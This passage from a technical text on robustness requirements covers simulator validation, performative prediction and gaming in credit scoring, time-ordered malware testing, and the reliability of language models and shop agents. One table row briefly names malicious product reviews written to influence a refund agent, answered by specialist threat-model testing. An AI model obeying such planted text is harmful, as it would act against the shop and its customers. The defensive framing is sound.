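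Randomisation covers only what the simulator can represent. If simulated rain dims the camera image but never leaves drops on the lens, randomising the rain will not prepare the policy for those drops. Conversely, Navarro and colleagues warn that when simulated road users behave implausibly, a model's poor predictions may reflect the simulation instead of a real weakness.

Radar usually copes with fog better than cameras or lidar but gives less detail, so a vehicle may carry all three. A simulation that tests whether the combination helps must apply each condition to all sensors at once. If it added fog only to the camera images, the lidar data would be unaffected and the system would look safer than it is.

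A team can measure how far to trust its simulator by repeating a sample of the simulated tests with the real machine. Suppose it repeats 200 braking tests on a track. The simulator predicted 10 failures and the real vehicle fails 18 times, but only 6 tests fail in both. The simulator missed 12 of the 18 real failures, so a million more simulated runs would give a precise but inaccurate failure rate. The team should find out what the 12 tests have in common, such as a wet surface, correct the simulator, and check it against new track tests. Until the simulated and track results agree, the team can use simulation to find possible failures but needs real driving to show that failures are rare enough.

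## Robustness requirements where people adapt to the model

People subject to credit scoring, fraud detection, malware detection and content moderation often change their behavior to get a different result. Loan applicants move debts between accounts, fraudsters split a large payment into small ones, and users misspell banned words. According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public scanning tools and change the code until no tool detects it. The resulting change in the data is a model-induced shift. These changes have no fixed size limit, so adversarial training within a small distance of each input offers little protection. Requirements for such systems should limit both the number of errors and how long a new trick may keep working.

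### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the bank uses a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces:

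PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters θ* are a stable point if

θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*),

where argmin_θ means the value of θ that gives the lowest result. At a stable point, retraining on the data that the model has produced returns the same model.

#### A credit threshold over two rounds of retraining

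A hypothetical bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 600. At that score 5% of borrowers default, and the bank breaks even. Each point below 600 adds 0.06 percentage points to the default rate. Applicants then learn to raise their scores without becoming less likely to default. They try harder when the threshold is higher, and each applicant's score rises by half the difference between the threshold and 500.

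When the bank sets the threshold at 600, applicants raise their scores by 50 points. A person who now scores 600 would have scored 550 before, and 8% of such people default. The bank now breaks even at a score of 650, so retraining raises the threshold to that level, and applicants respond again.

| Stage | Threshold | Points added | Original score of a borrower at the threshold | Default rate at the threshold |
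|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 600 | 50 | 550 | 8% |
| After one retraining | 650 | 75 | 575 | 6.5% |
| After two retrainings | 675 | 87.5 | 587.5 | 5.75% |
| Stable point | 700 | 100 | 600 | 5% |

Each retraining halves the cutoff's distance to 700, where it settles. The bank then accepts the same people it would have accepted at a cutoff of 600 if nobody had changed their score. The applicants who raised their scores have wasted their effort, and the rare applicant who did not is worse off. For example, the bank refuses a loan to an honest applicant with a score of 650, whose default risk is only 2%.

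#### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the following conditions hold:

- The data respond gradually. Changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere with at least a strength γ.
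- The response is weak enough, with ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.5, and β/γ is 1 if the bank chooses the threshold by minimising a squared error, so the distance halves each round. If applicants instead added 1.2 times the difference between the threshold and 500, the threshold would go from 600 to 720 and then 864, and never settle.

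When people respond abruptly to a model, retraining can also make it switch back and forth indefinitely. Suppose a fraud model starts checking gift-card purchases and the fraudsters move to other goods. The next model's training data then contains no gift-card fraud, so that model drops the check and the fraudsters return.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants using 18,357 real credit records and let the applicants manipulate three of ten features in response to the model. Repeated retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. The mathematical guarantee of convergence covered only the weakest response in the simulation. A bank will rarely know how strongly applicants respond (ε), but it can check whether successive models differ less and less.

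The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This fits malware poorly, because developers keep inventing new methods even when the detector stays the same. Neural networks also violate the convexity condition, since their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

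Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model's performative risk can be far from the minimum, and give methods for reducing that risk directly. But minimising this risk is not always best for the people the model makes predictions about. If predictions partly fulfil themselves, a bank can reduce its model's loss by exaggerating the differences between applicants, because this makes their outcomes more predictable.

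### Gaming and real improvement

The applicants in the example are gaming the score, because they change their features but not their risk of default. Someone who pays off a credit card may gain the same 50 points and also become less likely to default. If all the added points reflected such reductions in risk, 5% of borrowers with a score of 600 would still default, and the threshold would not need to change.

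Gaming and improvement often occur together. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. They may be saving to impress the lender, but the savings also help them repay a loan.

A bank can look for gaming by comparing default rates at the same score before and after a model's release. A rise from 5% to 8% at a score of 600 suggests gaming, but a recession could also cause it. If defaults rose just as much among people whose features had hardly changed, the economy is the more likely cause.

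Applicants have less incentive to game a score when its features are hard to fake. Suppose a feature has weight w in the score, and changing it by Δ takes effort that an applicant values at (c/2)·Δ² points. The applicant's best choice is Δ = w/c, which raises the score by w²/c. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the points gained, while making the feature ten times as hard to change (multiplying c by ten) cuts the gain to a tenth. A bank can reduce gaming by spreading the weight over several features and relying more on years of salary payments than on the number of open accounts.

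A field experiment in Kenya tested this idea. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid rewards based on the data. Decision rules that accounted for how hard each feature was to manipulate performed substantially better than standard machine learning. Such rules are somewhat less accurate on the original data, and they fail when someone finds an easy way to fake a feature that was thought hard to fake. They can also be unfair, because honest people may find the same features hard to improve. Favoring applicants with a long salary record, for instance, puts young people at a disadvantage.

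### Time-ordered tests

Splitting a dataset randomly into training and test data lets a model train on examples that are newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of every family into the training data. In use, the detector encounters families that did not exist when it was trained. A random split also puts examples of a new type of fraud in both the training and test data.

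*TESSERACT* (2018) measured the effect on Android malware detectors, and a 2024 paper by Kan, McFadden and colleagues, also titled *TESSERACT*, extended the work to 259,230 apps from five years. Both papers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Detector | Random splits | Time-ordered test |
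|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, tested on 2015–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2018, tested on 2015–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2024, tested on 2015–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2024, tested on 2015–2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Part of each gap may come from the amount of training data, since the models trained on apps from every year in the random splits but only on apps from 2014 in the time-ordered tests.

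Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. All training examples must be older than all test examples. Harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or the model may only learn to recognise old apps. The share of malware in the test must also be realistic, and they estimate that share at about 10% for Android. Breaking the last rule can hide the decay completely. In the 2018 study, Drebin scored 0.94 in a time-ordered test when 90% of the training and test apps were malware.

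They summarise performance over N periods by the area under time:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where P(k) is the score in period k. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6, but so do three scores of 0.6. Drebin's AUT over 48 months was 0.50, while its three-month values ranged from 0.75 to 0.14. The AUT is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but a requirement should set a minimum for every period.

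#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer malware studies find the same decay. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A standard detector trained on apps from 2013 had an F1 score of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016–2017 and 0.36 on those from 2018–2025. Combining information about an app's code, behaviour and structure raised the last figure to 0.48. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the paper reports the best combination for each model and period.

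Attackers did not cause all of this decay. The features of harmless apps changed more than those of malware, probably because Android and programming practices changed. A team that blames every drop on attackers may overlook ordinary changes it could have planned for.

In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of an older detector fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021, while the accuracy of a new system based on language models stayed between about 87% and 92%. The new system still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. If its language model was trained on text written after the test apps appeared, that text may have described them, which would break the first rule.

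The evidence on fraud is more mixed. One model in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) had an average precision of 0.925 in validation and 0.537 in a later period, but fraud was also rarer then, which lowers average precision even if the model is equally good. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) found that random splits of purchasing data inflated the correlation between predicted and true classes by 0.08 to 0.12. But in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), random splits raised the AUC on card fraud by 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 payments and by only 0.013 in the full set of 284,000, after a correction for the size of the training sets.

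Time-ordered tests need reliable dates and enough old data, and they keep the newest examples out of training until the test is over. Their main weakness is that old data only record how people responded to earlier models, and a new model may provoke a response that no existing dataset contains. Releasing the new model to a few customers first can reveal some problems, but fraudsters have little reason to adapt to a model that protects 1% of accounts.

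### Retraining when labels arrive late

Frequent retraining needs new labels, and paying experts to provide them is expensive. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which new files to label. The table gives average F1 scores for one type of model, with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless files. The BADGE method picks files that would change the model a lot and that differ from one another.

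| Labels for new files | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The model's own confident answers for 10% of files | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Experts label 1%, chosen at random | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Experts label 1%, chosen by BADGE | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Experts label 10%, chosen at random | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Experts label 10%, chosen by BADGE | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Experts label all files | 0.86 | 0.91 |

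Labelling 10% of files achieves most of the benefit, but 10% of the 1.5 million Windows files is still nearly 150,000. Letting the model label files itself is no substitute, because retraining on those labels reinforces its mistakes. Retraining slows the decay but does not stop it. In Kamol and colleagues' tests, a detector that received 400 new labels a month scored 0.96 on apps from 2014 and 0.71 on apps from 2018–2025.

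Choosing the cases a model is least confident about works only if its confidence remains informative. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found that methods with strong results on stored data did not always identify risky files consistently over time. Including a few randomly chosen cases in every batch provides a check on whether the model's confidence is still informative.

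Labels also take time to become reliable. *TESSERACT* cites evidence that antivirus verdicts stabilise after about a year. Suppose customers report 30% of fraudulent payments within a month and nearly all within four months. If there were 1,000 frauds last month, 700 are still labelled legitimate, and retraining immediately would train the model to accept the newest fraud methods. Waiting four months would let fraudsters keep using those methods in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to train on recent confirmed frauds, leave out recent payments that look doubtful, and recalculate each month's recall as more reports arrive. An alarm for input drift can prompt an earlier review, but it cannot show whether a new pattern is fraud.

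Attackers can exploit retraining too. If a content filter learns from user reports, a group can report posts it dislikes until the filter starts to remove similar ones.

### Selective labels and random review

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that the lender Lending Club had accepted 9.1% of applicants and Santander's Nordic consumer bank 35.2%. The missing repayment records, a problem known as selective labels, make it hard to discover good borrowers among the people a model refuses. In the threshold example, the bank could find the new break-even score because that score was above the old threshold. If the break-even score had fallen to 550, the bank would have had no repayment records at that score.

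Lenders often guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) propose a careful version in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, but conclude that correcting a model's evaluation is much more promising than correcting its training data.

A bank can find out how refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year and lends to 200 of them at random. If 20% default at a loss of $3,000 each, and the rest bring in $300 each, the sample costs $72,000. The bank can then estimate the default rate to within about 5.5 percentage points, but the sample is too small to give precise estimates for small groups within it. The 40 people who default are also worse off. Smaller loans reduce the harm, but people may repay them at different rates.

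In content moderation, a person can review a random post without publishing it, so the check mainly takes staff time. If reviewers check 1,000 of a million posts that the filter passed and find three that break the rules, the best estimate is 3,000 missed posts, with a 95% interval of about 600 to 8,800. Reviewers can get a more precise estimate by checking more of the posts with borderline scores and weighting the results by how likely each post was to be chosen. For payments, the bank can ask a random sample of customers whether a blocked payment was genuine, though a fraudster who controls the account may answer.

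### Limits for different errors

The same percentage can be harmless for one type of error and unacceptable for another. A bank that blocks 1% of a million genuine payments a day inconveniences 10,000 customers, perhaps to stop a few hundred frauds.

| Error | When the operator finds out | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | Weeks later, when the customer complains | Money lost per month, and the number of days one method of fraud may keep working |
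| Wrongly blocked payment | Within minutes, if the customer can confirm the payment | Share of genuine payments blocked, and the time needed to release them |
| Wrongly refused loan | Usually never | Share of creditworthy applicants refused in each group, estimated from a random sample |
| Wrongly removed post | After an appeal, if the author makes one | Share of removed posts that reviewers would restore in a random sample |

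Requirements for fraud detection need to limit how long a type of fraud can go undetected, because fraudsters repeat whatever works. Blocking a legitimate payment is easier to put right, so a bank can accept more of these errors if it releases the payments quickly. Someone wrongly refused a loan can lose a home or a business, and the bank does not find out that it made a mistake. A fall in missed defaults is therefore not enough to show that a credit model has improved, since the model may also be refusing more people who would have repaid.

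Readers can use published results to calculate how many false alarms come with each extra detection. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 95%, missed malicious apps over 48 months fell from 13,251 to 5,878. False alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891, or about six more for each additional malicious app found. The change is worthwhile only if missing a malicious app does more than six times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

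### US guidance on bank models

In April 2026, the US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

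It describes several practices that suit models to which people adapt:

- Testing before use may include "out-of-time" tests, which use data from a different period than the training data.
- Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened.
- Monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and market conditions change.
- Independent experts challenge the model and have enough standing to get it changed.
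- Banks also assess models that they buy from vendors.

If a model's results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each bank has to justify its own limits on missed fraud and refused loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time (OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

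The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI models, but not generative or agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. They planned to issue a public request for information on how banks use these systems. Until they issue further guidance, they expect banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems, such as a language model that reads loan applications.

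## Robustness requirements for language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing and code to continue text. Users give it a request, called a prompt, and it generates a reply. An agent uses such a model to take actions. The model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, and chooses the next step based on the result. A robustness requirement for these systems has the same four parts as any other, but each part is harder to specify.

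### Why the requirement is harder to write

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. Customers can type anything, so nobody can list all the agent's possible inputs. By contrast, the operating domain of a factory camera has attributes that a sensor can measure, such as brightness.

A prompt can also have many acceptable answers. Two good replies to a complaint may not share a single sentence, so a program cannot grade them against a stored answer. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) use instructions that a program can check. For example, one prompt asks for exactly two responses separated by six asterisks. When they alter it to ask for four responses, they change the checking function to match. These checks are exact, but they do not measure the quality of the responses. To judge quality, the shop needs people, or a second language model whose grades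 people have checked.

The same prompt can produce different outputs. Most chat systems choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences and the load on the server can change the result. An answer that changes after a prompt is reworded might therefore have changed even with the original wording.

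Most developers of large models do not disclose all their training data, so a tester cannot tell which prompts are out-of-distribution, or whether the model has seen a public test question with its answer. The shop should therefore define its requirement by the intended domain and test the model on questions the shop writes itself.

The requirement should treat four kinds of change separately, because a model that copes with typos may still fail halfway through a long task.

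| Kind of change | Example in the shop | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Cancel my order" becomes "dont want it anymore". | Give the same request in many wordings. |
| Subject matter | The shop opens in another country, with new products and customs rules. | Have staff grade replies to the new customers. |
| Long action sequences | Refunding three orders takes 30 steps. | Run whole tasks several times, with faults. |
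| Malicious text | Someone writes a product review to influence the agent. | Have specialists test against a stated threat model. |

### Changes in wording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of existing benchmarks without changing the right answers. They used four types of change:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
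- Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing has another language model reword the question.

Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. A language model checked whether the meaning survived by comparing 2,400 original questions with versions that had the riskiest word-level changes. It found five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer. Its verdicts matched human experts' verdicts 94% of the time.

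The table gives results for five of the eight main models, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks. Each drop is the one caused by the most harmful change of its type.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Word-level (points lost) | Padding (points lost) | Augmentation (points lost) | Paraphrasing (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
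| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by as much as about 21%. This matches the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when its prompts had extra quotation marks. Its accuracy fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test counts an answer only if the model puts it between specified markers, so the model probably got the format wrong more often than it didn't know the answer. Format errors still matter to a company whose software looks for those markers, but software that accepts other formats might avoid the problem. The typos were also severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for one.

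Among the six models with publicly available parameters, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking in 63% of cases, including cases where only two models with similar scores swapped places. The new rankings had an average correlation with the originals of 0.91 when the change was extra spaces around punctuation, but 0.63 when it was added line breaks. A buyer should therefore compare candidates using prompts in the format the finished system will use.

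Combined changes can do much more damage. Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45% on MMLU under some pairs, and the order of the two changes affected the result. Word-level changes such as splitting a word can be harmless in a question, but on HumanEval they cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because models copied the broken words into their programs, which then could not run.

In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning step by step before answering reduced the average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores. Newer models have since replaced both models.

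#### Separating wording from difficulty

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because the wording confuses it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y given D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y given D)].

The first term measures how much the average score differs between questions. The second measures how much the result varies between wordings of one question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

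Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each. It is right every time on question A and twice on question B.

- The model is right in 6 of 8 cases, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
- The average scores are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Each is 0.25 from the overall average of 0.75, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625.
- The variance between wordings is 0 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, which averages 0.125.

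The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, so two thirds of the variance comes from wording.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the models with public parameters, and for more than a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so ordinary variation between runs counts as an effect of wording. They also depend on which changes the tester includes.

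A model can have a high brittleness score and still make few errors. For example, a model might be tested on 100 questions in four wordings each. If it always gets 99 of them right and gets the last one right in half of its wordings, its accuracy is 99.5%, but its brittleness score is about 50%. Romanou and colleagues see a similar effect on MMLU and GPQA, where many models have reached similar levels of knowledge and wording accounts for over half of the variance. A requirement should therefore limit the share of requests whose outcome changes with the wording, and set a minimum accuracy.

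#### Results for newer models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4 with a typing error in one word out of ten. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with a high level of reasoning. Surprisingly, reasoning made the loss larger, but the test used only 100 examples per benchmark. The 5.7-point gap between the two settings under typing errors is about twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

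Typing errors also made smaller models less accurate, but filler words such as "um" had little effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how models read text, which is split into words or pieces of words called tokens. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, while "um" adds a familiar one. The number of tokens alone does not explain the loss of accuracy, because errors typical of scanned documents created even more tokens but barely affected a 70-billion-parameter model.

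Some of the accuracy that models lose on mathematics problems with typos is lost because the typos change the problem. For example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the answer, and no reader could recover the original number. When swapped characters fell on a number in a GSM8K problem that a model had first solved, the model then got it wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. *Brittlebench* avoids changing the problem by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

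Other studies of recent models disagree about how much wording matters, partly because they test different things. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) had models predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse when the programs were rewritten without changing what they do, or when they received different inputs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to attend first to a painting or a dog in the rain, and found no statistically reliable shift in their answers across 262 paraphrased prompts. This second result fits *Brittlebench*, where paraphrasing had only a small effect on most models. Typos and formatting therefore deserve at least as much testing as paraphrases.

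### New numbers, new users and new places

Changing the content of a problem can change its answer without changing the method needed to solve it. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) replaced the numbers in school mathematics problems with other small numbers and recalculated the answers. Three models' accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K problems they had solved correctly in their original form. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, most accuracy scores stayed near or above 98%.

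Testing only problems that a model first solved correctly exaggerates the drop in accuracy when the numbers are changed. A model with a 90% chance of solving any version of any problem would score 100% on the selected originals by definition and 90% on the new versions, an apparent 10-point drop even though changing the numbers had no effect. A fairer test runs both versions several times and includes problems that the model first got wrong.

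#### Shift in user prompts

Users also change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They sorted the English prompts by date, place and user group, defining the groups by when people began using the service and how often they used it.

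They then fine-tuned small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one part of the data and tested them on another. In each of 192 settings, GPT-4o compared replies from a model trained on shifted data with replies from a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test, and judged which reply was better. The similarity score in the table, MAUVE, is close to 1 when two collections of prompts are alike. Random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96.

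| Difference between training and test | Settings | Similarity of prompts | Shifted model lost (%) | Shifted model won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44 | 37 |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87 | 2 |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88 | 1 |

The shifted models lost 73% of all comparisons. A model can lose most comparisons with replies that are only slightly worse, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. Time had a modest effect, and the loss grew as the training data got older.

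The other two rows are harder to interpret. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often, possibly because frequent users send the same template repeatedly. Near-copies of a test prompt could then appear in the matching model's training data and give it an unfair advantage. Language may explain some of the effect of place, since one of the published example prompts from Paris is in French.

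A company that fine-tunes a small model on its customers' requests should therefore test it on customers who are not in the training data, and sample requests from every new market. The study did not test any large general models, so it does not establish how much performance they would lose.

### Consistency and robustness of agents

Users cannot tell from an agent's average success rate whether they can depend on it for a particular task. Suppose agent A always completes the same six tasks out of ten and never completes the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of completing each task. Both average 60%, but users can depend only on A, and only for the six tasks it always completes.

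| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Success in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The shop can give its staff the four tasks that agent A can't do, but it can't divide the work this way with agent B, because any task may fail. Measuring whether at least one of five runs succeeds is useful when someone can pick the best attempt, such as a program that passes its tests, but not for refunds, which must succeed every time.

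Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With few runs the formula is also too generous. An agent that succeeded on the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0.

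They measure robustness separately, as

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1).

They calculate it for three kinds of change:

- tool failures, such as timeouts and error messages
- changes in the environment, such as renamed fields or a new date format
- rewordings of the instructions

An agent whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% scores 0.9, as does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%, so the shop also needs a minimum success rate.

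Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, by amounts that differed widely between models. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. These findings come from only one way of connecting each model to its tools. With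 26 tasks, each run once, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so small differences between models on τ-bench may be due to chance.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list for agents that affect the outside world or keep a memory. It also recommends measuring the whole sequence of actions instead of only the final result. For example, an agent might refund the wrong customer, notice the mistake and take the money back. The accounts would be right at the end, but two customers would have received confusing messages.

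#### How errors add up over many steps

Small error rates compound in agents as they do in robots. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes 67% of 20-step tasks (0.98²⁰) and 36% of 50-step tasks. If a check after each step lets the agent correct 80% of its errors, these rates rise to 92% and 82%.

These figures assume that errors are independent. But an agent that misreads an order number in step 2 may carry the mistake through every later step, each of which looks correct on its own. Tests therefore need to include whole tasks as long as those the agent will handle.

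Retrying is a simple remedy for tool failures. If a task needs ten tool calls and each fails 20% of the time, an agent that gives up at the first failure completes 11% of tasks. With up to three attempts per call, it completes 92%, if the failures are unrelated. But when an agent issues a refund for a shop, the request may time out after the payment has gone through, and a retry would then pay the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject duplicates.

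### Measures and their evidence

#### Testing many wordings

Real requests are the best source of test wordings, because invented typos and paraphrases may not resemble what customers write. Before such requests exist, CheckList's invariance tests provide a starting point. As in any stability test, someone has to check that the variants keep their meaning.

The shop should also rerun the original prompt to measure ordinary variation between runs. If 6% of outcomes change when the same prompt runs twice and 10% change after a rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 4 percentage points. For agents, the test should compare what happens to the order and the money, since differently phrased replies can be equally good.

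#### Training on varied instructions

Developers can fine-tune a model on several wordings of each instruction. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of doing this on four models, two with about a billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion. Simply mixing the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but did not reliably make the answers to a given question more consistent.

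One reason may be that different wordings push the model's parameters in opposite directions. Sadrieh found such conflicts in 57% of the parameters of a billion-parameter model. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, so they partly cancel. The proposed remedy drops the smallest adjustments, then averages only those in the direction shared by most wordings. If three wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.3, while the new method gives 2.5.

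This nearly halved the variation between wordings in the two small models, which had all their parameters fine-tuned. It gave no such advantage in the larger models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. In one of the examples Sadrieh inspected, the treated model gave the same wrong answer for every wording.

Searching for a single best prompt also has limited value. On average, 54% of the variation between wordings depended on the combination of wording and question, so the best wording for one question was often not the best for another. A system can instead ask each question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This multiplies the computing needed and fails when most wordings lead to the same mistake.

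#### Cleaning up the input

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting typos before the model reads them did not work consistently. On questions about a passage of text, spell-checking recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to typing errors, but that was only three questions in a hundred, which could easily be luck. With swapped letters, spell-checking made results slightly worse because it sometimes chose a real but incorrect word.

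Asking a small model to repair its own input was much riskier. Accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. A larger model avoided this drop but recovered the lost accuracy in only one of four conditions. A team can still use exact rules to normalise things such as surplus spaces and line breaks. It should keep the original text and ask the customer when a number or name is unclear.

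#### Checking outputs with tools

Some errors are easy to detect after the model has answered. A model can avoid arithmetic mistakes by writing and running a short program, but this does not help if it has misunderstood the problem and written the wrong formula.

A check works best when it uses information that the model cannot alter. For example, a shop's software can calculate the correct refund from the order record and block the model from issuing any other amount. This would be useful because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in τ-bench. Software cannot check tone and helpfulness this way, so staff still have to review a sample of replies.

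#### Limiting what the agent can do

Rabanser and colleagues argue that more autonomous agents should meet higher reliability requirements. An agent that succeeds in 90% of cases and fails unpredictably in the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when it works alone. The shop could begin by having staff approve every refund, then let the agent issue small refunds itself once it has met set minimums for consistency and compliance with the rules.

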